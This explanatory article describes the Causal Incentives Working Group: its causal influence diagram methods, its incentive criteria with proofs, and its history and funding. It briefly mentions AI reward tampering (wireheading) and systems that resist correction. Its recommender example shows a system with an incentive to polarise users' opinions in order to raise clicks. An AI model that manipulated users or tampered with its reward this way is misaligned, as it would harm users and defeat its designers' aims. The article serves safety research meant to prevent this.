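# The Causal Incentives Working Group and its research on agents and their incentives

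## Causal diagrams and the questions the group asks of them

The Causal Incentives Working Group is a small collaboration between Google DeepMind and university researchers. Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt founded it in late 2020, according to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. The group uses causal models, mathematical descriptions of what affects what, to study agents, which are systems that act as if they were trying to steer the world in some direction. In *Introduction to Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Everitt, Hammond and colleagues say they hope this will help AI designers avoid risky kinds of agent and help regulators decide what counts as evidence of safety.

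Most of the tools predate the group and come from decision analysis and the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. They can be explained with a single example, a heated room.

### Observing a value and setting it

Suppose a faulty timer switches a heater on for a random half of days. The room gets warm on nine in ten days when the heater is on and one in ten when it is off. A thermometer hangs on the wall. A causal graph of this room has one node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects, which gives heater → room → thermometer. The arrows may not form a loop. According to the tutorial *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023), A directly causes B if an outside intervention that changed A would also change B while every other variable in the model stayed fixed.

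Someone who finds the room warm can conclude that the heater is on with probability 0.9. If someone instead warms the room by filling it with guests, the chance that the heater is on stays at 0.5, because guests don't affect the timer. In Pearl's notation, P(heater on | room warm) is 0.9, while P(heater on | do(room warm)) is 0.5. The room is warm with probability 0.9 whether one finds the heater on or turns it on, because whatever turns the heater on affects the room's warmth only through the heater. The doctoral thesis *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) works through the same figures for a garden sprinkler and the health of the grass.

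Hammond, Everitt and colleagues explain in *Causality: A Brief Introduction* why records of past days, however long, cannot supply the second kind of probability by themselves. An analyst can split the joint distribution into P(heater) × P(room | heater) or into P(room) × P(heater | room), and both products give the same table of frequencies. But an intervention replaces one of the factors, and which one depends on the direction of the arrow.

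Setting a variable's value also requires some agreement on what the variable is. In the comments on that post, a reader objected that an observer must first divide the world into parts, and that an AI system might divide it differently from a person. The group agreed that causality is relative to a choice of variables, but replied that once there is a definite way to measure and set each variable, every experimenter will get the same distribution of results. On this view, a thermometer in the sun and a thermometer in the shade measure two different variables, and problems arise when the same name is used for both.

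A structural causal model (SCM) adds equations to the graph. It has four parts:

- the variables of interest (endogenous variables);
- a noise term for each of them (exogenous variables);
- a function for each variable, which computes its value from its direct causes, or parents, and its noise term;
- a probability distribution over the noise terms, which are independent of one another.

Drawing the noise at random and then computing the functions in order, from causes to effects, gives every variable a value. In the heated room, the heater's noise term is the timer's coin toss, and the room's noise term can be the weather. Out of every ten days, one is sunny, and the room is warm whether or not the heater is on. One is windy, and the draughty room is cold either way. The other eight are calm, and the room is warm exactly when the heater is on.

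A hard intervention such as do(heater on) replaces the heater's equation with a constant. Any arrows into the heater disappear, and the other equations stay the same. A soft intervention replaces a variable's equation with a different one that has the same inputs. Draught-proofing the windows is a soft intervention on the room's temperature. The equation still takes the heater and the weather as inputs, but it now gives the same result on windy days as on calm ones, so the chance of a warm room with the heater on rises from 0.9 to 1.

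Researchers can also use SCMs to work out what would have happened in other circumstances. Suppose the heater is on and the room is warm, and we want to know whether the room would have been warm with the heater off. Those two facts rule out wind, leaving calm weather (probability 0.8) and sun (0.1). The room would have been warm without the heater only if it was sunny, so the probability is 0.1/0.9, or one in nine. Now suppose instead that the weather has no effect and that a wiring fault reverses the heater's effect one day in ten. This model gives the same frequencies and the same result for every experiment on heater and room, but the probability is now zero. The room was warm with the heater on, so there was no fault that day, and turning the heater off would have left the room cold. Carey makes the same point with a pair of sprinkler models, and reports the criticism that nobody can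 confirm such counterfactuals without assumptions that no experiment could test. This criticism applies to the group's own work, because some of its definitions compare an agent's actual decision with the one it would have made in other circumstances.

### What follows from the arrows alone

Analysts seldom know all the equations of an SCM. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore treats a causal diagram as a way of encoding assumptions about an SCM that can't be fully specified. Many different SCMs fit the same diagram, but the arrows alone still support many conclusions. The main tool for drawing them is d-separation, a rule for deciding whether learning about one variable can give an observer information about another, given what the observer already knows. The rule examines every path between the two variables, whichever way the arrows point, and breaks each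 path into segments that each fit one of three patterns.

Heater → room → thermometer is a chain. The heater's state carries information about the thermometer reading only through the room's temperature. Knowing that temperature blocks the path, so the heater's state then adds no information about the reading.

In a fork, the middle variable is a common cause of the other two. People put on jumpers when a room is cold, so thermometer ← room → jumpers is a fork. Low readings and jumpers go together although neither causes the other. Knowing the room's temperature blocks this path too.

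The rule is reversed for a collider, a variable where two arrows meet. The heater and the weather both affect the room's temperature (heater → room ← weather). While the temperature is unknown, knowing that the day was sunny tells us nothing about the heater. Knowing the temperature opens the path. If the room is warm, the heater is on with probability 0.9, but if we also learn that the day was sunny, the probability falls back to 0.5, because the sun would have warmed the room anyway. Reading the thermometer, which is downstream of the room, also opens the path.

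Two variables are d-separated, given a set of known variables, when that set blocks every path between them. The set blocks a chain or fork if it contains the middle variable, and a collider if it contains neither the middle variable nor anything downstream of it. D-separated variables are independent in every SCM with that graph. Variables that are not d-separated are dependent in at least one such SCM and, as Carey notes, in almost all of them. In the fourth post of the group's introductory series, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain that information can flow both ways along an arrow but influence flows only forwards, a distinction used throughout the later work. For example, a warm room is evidence that the heater is on, but warming the room will not switch the heater on.

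### Putting a decision into the diagram

Decision analysts began using influence diagrams in the 1970s to help people make good decisions. An influence diagram is a graph whose nodes are divided into chance nodes, decisions and utilities. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) instead use these diagrams to predict what a machine learning system will do once training has optimised it for an objective. They also require every arrow to be causal, which ordinary influence diagrams do not, and call the result a causal influence diagram (CID).

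If the faulty timer is replaced with a thermostat that chooses the heater setting, that setting becomes a decision node, which the group draws as a rectangle. Weather and room remain chance nodes, drawn with rounded edges. Two utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, represent the thermostat's objective. One adds 1 for a warm room, and the other subtracts 0.2 for fuel when the heater runs. Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows. An arrow into a decision is called an information link and means that the agent has access to the value at the arrow's source when it decides, so an arrow from weather to heater means that the thermostat has a weather sensor.

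The diagram leaves the decision without an equation. The agent supplies it, in the form of a policy: a function from what the agent observes, plus a noise term in case it randomises, to a decision. Add the policy to the equations for the other nodes and the whole becomes an ordinary SCM, with a definite expected utility, the average of the summed utilities over all the noise. An optimal policy is one that makes this average as high as possible. (The group's name for a CID with its equations and noise but no policy yet is a structural causal influence model, or SCIM.)

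The thermostat's best policy is to heat only on calm days. Utility is then 1 on sunny days, 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 on calm days and 0 on windy days, so expected utility is 0.1 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.74. Without the information link, the thermostat must do the same thing whatever the weather. The best policy is then to heat every day, which yields 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.70, so the sensor adds 0.04 to expected utility.

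Everitt, Carey and colleagues write in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* that a CID specifies the agent's decisions, its objectives, the causal relationships in its environment and the limits on its information. Other researchers also use CIDs. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has language-model agents draw up a CID of their task before acting and revise it as they go. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses CIDs to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

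### Why the arrows must be causal

*Agent Incentives* and Carey's thesis share an appendix that shows what goes wrong when an arrow in a causal diagram points the wrong way. Its example is abstract, but a heating system can illustrate it. Suppose a radiator is hot (1) or cold (0) with equal probability, and a dial on the wall always agrees with it. A thermostat controls only a fan heater, also 1 or 0, and its utility is the sum of the radiator and fan values. The dial could be a valve that heats the radiator or a gauge that displays the radiator's state.

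| | The dial is a valve | The dial is a gauge |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | dial → radiator | radiator → dial |
| Chance that both are at 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best expected utility, dial left alone | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Best expected utility, dial set to 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

The two diagrams give the same probability for every combination of values under any policy for the fan. But an agent that could set the dial would gain half a unit if the dial is a valve and nothing if it is a gauge.

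The same appendix has a case in which two diagrams differ downstream of the decision. The thermostat's switch turns on a fan and a second device. In the first diagram, the fan and the device each add one unit of warmth. In the second, the fan adds two units and the device is only an indicator lamp. The probabilities again match under every policy. The diagrams give different results if the switch stays on but the device is forced into the state it would have had with the switch off. Utility then drops from 2 to 1 in the first diagram and stays at 2 in the second. This kind of hypothetical, called a nested counterfactual, isolates the part of a decision's effect that runs through one chosen variable.

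In the 1990s, David Heckerman and Ross Shachter set out a weaker notion of causality for influence diagrams. It constrains only what lies downstream of a decision, and only in part, so all four of these diagrams satisfy it. The group therefore requires the stricter kind. *Agent Incentives* notes that its results on the value of observing a variable also hold for non-causal diagrams. However, questions about control, and about how a decision responds to changes upstream of it, depend on the direction of every arrow.

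### Three questions

Once the decisions and utilities are marked, the group asks what the agent wants to know and what it wants to control. Here the agent "wants" whatever would raise its expected utility, and the group uses four incentive concepts to make this precise. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) write in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that this kind of analysis is appealing because it assumes only that the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals, and needs no details of how the agent works inside. They concede that its predictions are imperfect.

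Marking a node as a decision assumes that the system contains an agent. In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed a formal definition of agency to guide the modelling. Such a definition has to distinguish a thermostat that follows a fixed rule from one that adapts. If the windows are draught-proofed, the fixed-rule thermostat still leaves the heater off on windy days, and its expected utility stays at 0.74. A thermostat that learns of the change and revises its policy will heat on windy days too, raising its expected utility to 0.82. Hammond and colleagues therefore distinguish interventions to which an agent can adapt its policy from those that come too late for it to adapt. They represent both with mechanism variables, which are extra nodes for the rules that govern the ordinary variables.

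Systems differ in how well they adapt, which raises the question of how strongly a system pursues a goal. Carey, Fox and Everitt broadly equate agency with goal-directedness, and list dimensions along which agents differ, including how much they can influence, how robust they are and how fast they adapt. Everitt, Hammond and colleagues want a concrete measure of goal-directedness to detect agency in artificial systems and to notice when people are losing theirs. For example, a thermostat that keeps a room warm despite new windows, a new heater and a change of season seems more goal-directed than one that copes only with new windows, and such a measure would quantify the difference.

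## How the group formed, who joined it and who paid

### DeepMind papers and Oxford conversations

The research began before the group formed. In a January 2019 talk at Cambridge's engineering department, *Observation and Intervention Incentives in Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt (2019) described how to use an influence diagram to identify which variables a machine learning system has an incentive to observe and which it has an incentive to control. The group later renamed these incentives value of information and value of control. Everitt was already working at DeepMind, the London AI company that Google owns.

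In the same year, Everitt wrote *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* with Pedro Ortega, Elizabeth Barnes and Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders. The paper is about agents that make a single decision. Everitt and Legg also wrote *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* that year with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, for a workshop at IJCAI, a large AI conference. Carey was not an author of either paper.

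Carey was then at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005. In the acknowledgements to a doctoral thesis, Carey recalls talking with Everitt at FHI in 2019 about Pearl's causal models and what they might offer AI safety. According to the *FHI Final Report*, the institute had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic, and let people set up their own subgroups with wide autonomy.

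The conversations soon led to joint work. Carey's CV lists two talks in 2019 titled *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, one at DeepMind's safety seminar and one at a DeepMind workshop in Iceland, as well as a lecture and tutorial for doctoral students at Oxford on incentives. Carey, Everitt, Legg and Eric Langlois of the University of Toronto published a paper with the same title in 2020.

### The two founders

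Everitt trained as a mathematician. According to a biography from the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, Everitt earned a bachelor's degree from Stockholm University in 2010, with a thesis on automated theorem proving, and a master's in 2013, with a thesis on universal induction. Everitt's early papers were about idealised rational agents. Some examined when such an agent would rewrite its own goals, or tamper with its reward signal instead of doing its task (known as wireheading). Another dealt with causal and evidential decision theory, two accounts of rational choice that differ on whether an agent should consider only what its action causes, or also what its action is evidence for. The group later returned to both subjects.

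Carey has a medical degree from Monash University in Australia and a master's in bioinformatics from Imperial College London. In 2016 and 2017 Carey was an assistant research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that worked on the theory of keeping very capable AI systems under control, and an intern at FHI. Carey interned at OpenAI in 2018, joined FHI as a research fellow that November, and led its AI safety team from 2019 to 2022. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, a 2018 paper by Carey, is about whether a system that learns its goals from people will accept correction from them. A chapter of Carey's later thesis covers the same question.

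### Late 2020 or 2021

A notice from the Future of Humanity Institute dates the group's founding to late 2020, while Carey's CV gives "2021-present". The dates may differ only because they refer to different starting points. The group's first conference papers came out in early 2021, and by June Everitt and colleagues had launched a website, causalincentives.com, to collect links to papers and software.

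Members of the group were already working together before it was founded. FHI credits the new group with four papers, at least two of which developed from earlier work. *Agent Incentives* replaced the 2019 paper on single decisions and the 2020 paper by Carey and others. The paper on reward tampering, by Everitt, Krakovna, Kumar and Marcus Hutter, had circulated in earlier versions before the journal *Synthese* accepted it.

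FHI describes the first members only as researchers from Oxford and Toronto, but the early papers show who some of them were. *Agent Incentives* lists Langlois's affiliations as DeepMind, the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto. Lewis Hammond and James Fox, both at Oxford, worked with Everitt and two Oxford computer scientists, Alessandro Abate and Michael Wooldridge, on extending influence diagrams to games with several players. Everitt, Carey, Hammond, Fox, Langlois and Legg signed the June 2021 post that announced the website.

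### Who counted as a member

The clearest count of members comes from a slide in a tutorial that Carey, Fox and Everitt taught in July 2023 at UAI, a conference on reasoning under uncertainty. The slide lists 13 members with their affiliations. Five were at Oxford, two at Imperial College London and two at Google DeepMind. New York University, King's College London, University College London and the University of Barcelona had one each. Langlois was no longer on the list, and neither was anyone else from Toronto.

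The slide can be set against the 20 papers on the Causal Incentives Working Group's website, which run from 2019 to 2024.

| Member in July 2023 | Affiliation on the slide | Papers on the group's list |
|---|---|---|
| Tom Everitt | Google DeepMind | 18 |
| Ryan Carey | Oxford | 8 |
| James Fox | Oxford | 4 |
| Matt MacDermott | Imperial | 4 |
| Lewis Hammond | Oxford | 3 |
| Jon Richens | Google DeepMind | 3 |
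| Francis Rhys Ward | Imperial | 2 |
| Shreshth Malik, David Hyland | Oxford | 0 |
| Sebastian Benthall | New York University | 0 |
| Milad Kazemi | King's College London | 0 |
| Damiano Fornasiere | Barcelona | 0 |
| Reuben Adams | University College London | 0 |

Six of the 13 members had no paper on the list, although two of them, Benthall and Kazemi, helped write the group's introductory posts. The 20 papers have 26 authors in total, 19 of whom are not on the slide. These 19 include DeepMind staff such as Legg, Krakovna and Zachary Kenton, and professors such as Abate and Wooldridge. Membership was evidently looser than co-authorship and probably meant taking part in the meetings.

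Everitt, by contrast, wrote or co-wrote all but two of the papers on the list. The exceptions are a paper on players with imperfect memory in multi-agent diagrams and one on defining harm, which Richens wrote with two people from outside the group. Carey's eight papers all date from 2023 or earlier.

The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, a survey of research programmes in the field, later gave a much vaguer estimate of between one and ten full-time equivalents, and named Everitt, MacDermott, Ward, Richens and Carey. The reviewers had spent about an hour on each entry and used only public information. Their range is still a useful reminder that 13 members did not amount to 13 full-time researchers, since most of the people on the slide had a thesis to write or another job.

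### Meetings without an institution

The group is not a legal entity. On its website, it calls itself "a collection of researchers" and invites people who work on related topics and want to join its meetings to write to Everitt. Members list their employers and universities on their papers. They share a reading list, a set of definitions and some software, including PyCID, a Python library that computes optimal policies and checks diagrams for incentives.

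Doctoral supervision also held the group together. Abate and Wooldridge supervised James Fox at Oxford, and his Schmidt Sciences profile lists Everitt as a third supervisor. The statistician Robin Evans supervised Carey's doctorate, and Carey regularly wrote papers with Everitt. At Imperial, Francesco Belardinelli supervised MacDermott, and the two wrote papers with Everitt. In each case a university was responsible for the student, and someone at DeepMind contributed to the research. None of the university supervisors appears on the 2023 slide.

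### Who paid

The group had no institution and therefore no payroll, so each member was paid through their own job or studentship. Google DeepMind employed Everitt and Richens, and Carey was a research intern there from July to October 2022.

Carey's main support came from Oxford, and much of that money probably came from Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. FHI employed Carey from November 2018 to July 2022, and Open Philanthropy was its most important funder in those years. According to FHI's final report, Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, although a large part of the second grant was still unspent when FHI closed. Carey began a doctorate in statistics in 2020, and in the thesis thanks Open Philanthropy for "the generous funding that made my studies possible".

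Open Philanthropy's support for Carey's studies may have come through a $939,263 grant it made to FHI in February 2020 for new doctoral positions. The date fits, but the grant notice doesn't name any students. FHI had been running a scholarship programme for Oxford doctoral students since 2018, and a University of Oxford profile lists Lewis Hammond as one of the institute's doctoral affiliates, though this doesn't show that FHI paid for Hammond's degree.

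Other students came through centres for doctoral training, British university programmes that train doctoral students in cohorts, usually with a stipend. James Fox was in one called AIMS, according to the University of Oxford. MacDermott was in the Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI, according to Imperial College London.

The 2024 review lists the work's funders as EA Funds, which distributes donations from the effective altruism movement; Manifund, an online platform for grants; and DeepMind. Its other entries give a sum for publicly announced funding, but this entry has no sum, only a remark that some of the funding came "tacitly" from DeepMind. That is a fair description, because the project's main cost is the working time of people paid from other budgets, and any total for the group would be a guess.

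### The closure of FHI

The Future of Humanity Institute, where the founders had talked in 2019, was in trouble by the time the group formed. It was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020, according to the institute's closing statement. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

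This is FHI's side of the story, and in its final report it bitterly blamed "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". One of its administrators calculated that it took 308 emails to get a single small grant into FHI's account after both the donor and the university had approved it. The working group held no money, so it avoided this process.

The closure itself seems to have done the group little direct harm. Carey had left the staff in July 2022. According to the business directory The Org, Hammond had been research director of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems, since January 2022. Nobody on the July 2023 slide, nine months before the closure, listed FHI as an affiliation. The earlier freeze may have mattered more. FHI says the freeze drove away lead researchers and most of a promising junior cohort, and while it lasted the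 institute could not have hired anyone to work with Carey on incentives.

### Where the students went

More people left the group because they graduated than because FHI closed. Carey's thesis is dated June 2024. Fox finished a doctorate at Oxford and became research director of the London Initiative for Safe AI, a centre that houses researchers from universities, companies and nonprofits. Fox now leads the AI Safety Science programme at Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation.

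MacDermott and Ward both completed doctorates at Imperial, Ward's on deception by AI systems. Both then worked at LawZero, the nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer kinds of AI. In January 2026 MacDermott joined Coefficient Giving as an associate program officer for technical AI safety. Ward has also worked at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, and at the British government's AI Security Institute. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Ward is now research director of Arrow, a new AI safety nonprofit in London.

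At least four of the students on the 2023 slide stayed in AI safety, but in senior or grant-making posts that involve little or no work with causal diagrams. Ward now lists interests in monitoring AI systems, evaluating what they can do, and technical governance. The other three, Fox, Hammond and MacDermott, work for organisations that fund research. MacDermott's employer is the renamed Open Philanthropy, which had paid for Carey's studies.

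### A Google DeepMind team, and the group in 2026

As the students left, DeepMind's share of the group grew. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists the Causal Incentives Working Group among Google DeepMind's safety teams, alongside those for interpretability and loss of control. It names five authors from the group's paper list among the company's safety researchers: Everitt, Richens, Kenton, Krakovna and Sebastian Farquhar. The 2024 survey in the same series had listed the group under theory, with DeepMind as one of three funders.

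There is some reason to doubt the label "team". Arb Research's reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and describe themselves as non-specialists in nearly all of the material. None of the 14 outputs they list for Google DeepMind that year is a paper on causal incentives. The members also describe their jobs differently. Everitt's 2025 profile reads "AGI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, leading causalincentives.com", which sounds more like an employee's project than a department. A profile copied in May 2026 describes Richens as a research scientist on the company's alignment team.

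This overlap shows in the 2023 tutorial. Many of its public slides, including several on the group's own papers, carry the heading "Confidential to DeepMind FTEs only" (full-time employees). The presenters most likely reused slides from a talk inside the company and forgot to remove the label.

The two DeepMind members have continued to publish together. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists two of their papers from the 2025 meeting of ICML, one of the field's main conferences: *General Agents Need World Models*, by Richens, Everitt and David Abel, and *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, by Alexis Bellot, Richens and Everitt. Neither Abel nor Bellot was on the 2023 slide.

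In March 2026 the Causal Incentives Working Group's website was still online with the same invitation to collaborate, but the first paper on its list was still one from 2024. The outdated page is weak evidence that the group has stopped meeting, especially since the page's owner was still advertising it in late 2025. In 2026 the group still exists in name, and its research continues at Google DeepMind under Everitt and Richens. It is unclear how many people outside the company still take part, and the 13 names listed in 2023 are no longer a reliable guide to the group's membership.

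## The case for reading incentives from a diagram

The group's first position is that a designer can rule out some dangerous incentives before training a system, by inspecting a diagram of the system and its surroundings. While tests on a finished model give evidence about that model, a result about the diagram covers every system trained on the same objective with the same inputs, whatever its architecture, provided it is good at getting utility. Carey and colleagues see this as the approach's main virtue for fairness, since an auditor can assess a whole training regime instead of each trained model separately. The analysis needs only the diagram's arrows, many of which the designer settles by choosing the system's objective and inputs.

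Everitt, Fox and colleagues add that inferring most kinds of incentive requires a causal model. If so, anyone who reasons about incentives already relies on such a model, and drawing it only makes the assumptions visible. Their claim has less support than the rest of the position. It rests on a result by other researchers, and the same post lists extending that result to more kinds of incentive as future work.

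The main theorems come from *Agent Incentives*, in which Everitt and colleagues study diagrams with a single decision. This setting includes supervised learning, where the decision is a prediction. It also includes sequences of actions, if one treats the choice of the whole policy as one decision.

### Four kinds of incentive

A variable has value of information if the agent could do better by seeing it before deciding. The test compares the best attainable expected utility with and without an information link from the variable to the decision. In the heated room, a weather sensor raises the thermostat's best expected utility by 0.04, so the weather has value of information. The definition excludes variables downstream of the decision, because linking them back to it would create a cycle.

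A variable has value of control if the agent's maximum expected utility would rise if it could choose both its policy and a new equation for that variable. In the thermostat example, the weather has value of control because a thermostat that could set the weather would make every day sunny and score 1. The definition applies even though no thermostat can do this.

The other two concepts do take account of what the agent can observe and affect. A policy responds to a variable if forcing that variable to some value would change the decision in at least one setting of the noise. A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. The thermostat's one optimal policy heats only on calm days, so turning a calm day windy switches the heater off, and the weather has a response incentive. The policy stays fixed in this test because the change comes too late for the agent to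 adapt.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable when its decision can change its utility through that variable. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain this by imagining two copies of the decision, one that acts only through the variable and one that acts in every other way. On a calm day the thermostat heats and scores 0.8. If the first copy is set to "off" and the second stays on, the room is as cold as it would be without the heater, but the heater still burns fuel, and the score drops to −0.2. The thermostat therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the room's temperature. It has none on the weather, which neither copy can change.

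### The minimal reduction and the four criteria

Three of the four criteria depend on first finding the observations that an optimal agent can ignore. An observation is nonrequisite if the decision and the agent's other observations d-separate it from every utility downstream of the decision, so that it adds no information about those utilities. Deleting the information links from these observations gives the minimal reduction of the diagram, a term that *Agent Incentives* takes from the statisticians Steffen Lauritzen and Dennis Nilsson.

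*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a fitness app that recommends how many calories to eat. The app sees the user's step count and an estimate of walking distance calculated from the step count alone. Physical activity affects both the step count and the user's fitness, which is the utility. Once the app knows the step count, the distance estimate adds no information, so the link from the estimate to the recommendation can be removed. The link from the step count stays because the step count is evidence about physical activity.

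In the table, D is the decision, o is what the agent observes, D(x) is the decision after someone forces X to the value x, and X(d) is the value X would take if the decision were d.

| Incentive on X | Formal condition | A one-decision diagram permits it exactly when |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Best expected utility with the link X → D exceeds the best without it | X would be a requisite observation if the link X → D were there |
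| Response incentive | For every optimal policy, some x and some setting of the noise give D(x) ≠ D | The minimal reduction has a directed path from X to D |
| Value of control | Best expected utility over policies and new equations for X exceeds the best over policies alone | The minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility |
| Instrumental control incentive | For some o and d, every optimal policy has a different expected utility, given o, when X is held at X(d) | The diagram has a directed path from D through X to a utility |

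The last criterion doesn't need the minimal reduction. A path that starts at the decision can't return to it without forming a loop, so the path never includes an information link.

Under the criteria, two variables in the fitness app have value of control. The app would gain from raising physical activity, which improves fitness directly. It would also gain from better firmware in the step counter, but only because a more accurate count leads to better advice. It would gain nothing from improving the distance estimate.

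All four checks are path searches, which a person can do by hand on a small diagram. For larger diagrams, the group has an open-source library, PyCID, which also handles diagrams with several agents.

### Why the criteria hold

A criterion is sound if every incentive it rules out is absent from every model with that diagram. The proofs start from the fact that some optimal policy ignores all nonrequisite observations. An agent following any optimal policy can instead always act as if it had seen one fixed possible reading of those observations. The actual readings add no information about the utilities it can affect, so the new policy has the same expected utility.

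The criterion for value of information is sound because the agent does as well without the observation as with it. For response incentives, suppose the minimal reduction has no directed path from X to the decision. Then setting X to a new value can't affect the inputs of an optimal policy that ignores nonrequisite observations, so the decision stays the same. There is no response incentive on X, because that would require every optimal policy to respond to X, and this policy doesn't.

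The argument for value of control is similar. Whatever new equation X is given, the agent can adopt a best policy for it that again ignores observations it doesn't need. If the minimal reduction has no path from X to a utility, the new equation doesn't affect utility, so the agent could have scored as much without it. For instrumental control, a missing path means that either the decision doesn't affect X or X doesn't affect utility. In both cases, holding X at the value it would have under another decision doesn't change utility.

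Completeness is the converse property that whenever the criterion fails to rule out an incentive, at least one model with that diagram has the incentive. The proofs construct such a model. For instrumental control, each variable on the path from decision to utility copies the one before it, and everything else is set to zero. The agent chooses 1 and gets a utility of 1. If X were held at the value it would take had the agent chosen 0, the utility would fall to 0.

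Value of information is harder to prove, because X can be statistically dependent on a utility without being worth knowing. If X is not d-separated from a utility, the two may be dependent, but observing X could reveal only that results will be more spread out than usual, without changing the average result of any option. The proof therefore needs a model in which the agent can't reach its best score without observing X.

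A simplified version uses two coins, each worth +1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent chooses +1 or −1, and its utility is its choice multiplied by the second coin, so it does best by matching that coin. It sees the first coin, which is independent of the second. It also sees the product of the two coins, a collider, which is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever the second coin shows. With either observation alone, the agent's expected utility is 0. With both, it can multiply the first coin by the product to recover the second coin and score 1 every time. The full proof extends this construction to paths with more colliders, always using one more coin than there are colliders.

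Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen attempted a completeness proof in 1999. Taken literally, their criterion treats the observation being tested as already known, so it misses useful observations. Everitt and colleagues describe theirs as the first correct proof. Two other teams, they report, independently reached the same result after the 2019 draft appeared, so the result for value of information is well supported.

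Because these criteria are complete, no other test based on the diagram alone could rule out an incentive that they fail to rule out. Doing so requires facts about the equations relating the variables.

### The grade predictor

The first worked example in *Agent Incentives* is a hypothetical university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades and admits students based on the predictions. An applicant's race affects which high school they attend, the school affects the quality of their education, and their education affects their grade. The predicted grade is the decision, and its accuracy is the utility. The model's inputs are the applicant's high school and gender. By assumption, gender has no effect on grades.

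The only arrow out of gender leads to the prediction, so gender carries no information about the grade, and the minimal reduction removes its link. High school affects the grade through education, which the model doesn't observe, so the link from high school to the prediction stays. The minimal reduction still contains the path race → high school → predicted grade. An optimal predictor may therefore have to respond to race, but it never has to respond to gender.

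By a standard definition, a predictor is counterfactually fair if its decision about a person would have been the same had that person's race been different, along with everything race affects. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies violate this condition exactly when race has a response incentive. Race and gender are both upstream of the prediction, so a badly made predictor could be unfair on either count, but only for race can the pursuit of accuracy itself make the predictor unfair.

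Race has no value of information here, because the high school already conveys everything that race could reveal about a student's education, but race can still have a response incentive. The proposed remedy is to withhold the high school from the model, which removes the path from race to the prediction. But race then gains value of information, so the model would use race if it became available, perhaps through an unforeseen correlation with some other input.

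In this small diagram, the remedy leaves gender as the only input. Gender doesn't help predict grades, so the best the model can do is give every applicant the same predicted grade. A real university would need other evidence of ability that race doesn't affect.

### The content recommender

The second example is a system that chooses which posts to show a user and gets utility from clicks. It has a model of the user's original opinions. The posts may change those opinions, and clicks depend on both the posts and the resulting opinions. The designers want posts that suit the user, but they don't want the system to use polarising material to make the user click more predictably.

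Every variable here except the decision has a directed path to clicks in the minimal reduction, so the diagram permits value of control on all of them. This includes the user's original opinions, which were fixed before the system chose anything. Fewer variables meet the criterion for instrumental control, because only clicks and influenced opinions lie on a path from the posts to the utility.

The paper gives no numbers for this example, so the ones below are invented. The user clicks on a moderate post with probability 0.55, and the post doesn't change their opinion. The user clicks on an extreme post with probability 0.50 if their opinion doesn't change. But the extreme post changes their opinion with probability 0.8, which raises the click probability by 0.2. Its overall click probability is 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.66, so the optimal policy is to show the extreme post.

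If the system shows the extreme post but the user's opinion is held where the moderate post would have left it, the click probability falls from 0.66 to 0.50, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on opinion. Opinion also has value of control, because a system that could shift it for certain would raise the click probability to 0.70.

Suppose instead that a shift adds only 0.05. The extreme post then scores 0.54, and the moderate post scores higher. If a shift affects only clicks on extreme posts, the user's opinion now makes no difference to the system's score, and the incentive is gone. The diagram is the same in both cases, so the criterion can show only that a diagram permits an incentive.

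The definition also requires only that influence through the variable change utility, in either direction. Suppose the extreme post yields 0.70 directly, and a shift in opinion now reduces utility by 0.1. The post scores 0.62 and is still the best choice. Holding the opinion fixed would raise the score to 0.70, but the system has an instrumental control incentive on opinion under the definition.

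Carey's thesis separates the two cases with a stricter test, called subtractive intent. The test holds the variable at the value that a worse alternative would have produced, and checks whether the optimal choice then does no better than that alternative. In the original case, the extreme post drops to 0.50, below the moderate post's 0.55, so it is worth showing only because it shifts the opinion. In the reversed case, the extreme post scores 0.70 and still beats the moderate post, so there is no subtractive intent. Both concepts have the same graphical criterion, and the diagram doesn't show which case applies.

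To remove the incentive, Everitt and colleagues propose changing the utility to count the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, rather than actual clicks. No path then runs from the posts through influenced opinions to the utility. The system still has a reason to pick posts the user would like, because predicted clicks depend on the posts. With the original invented numbers, the moderate post now scores higher, at 0.55 to 0.50.

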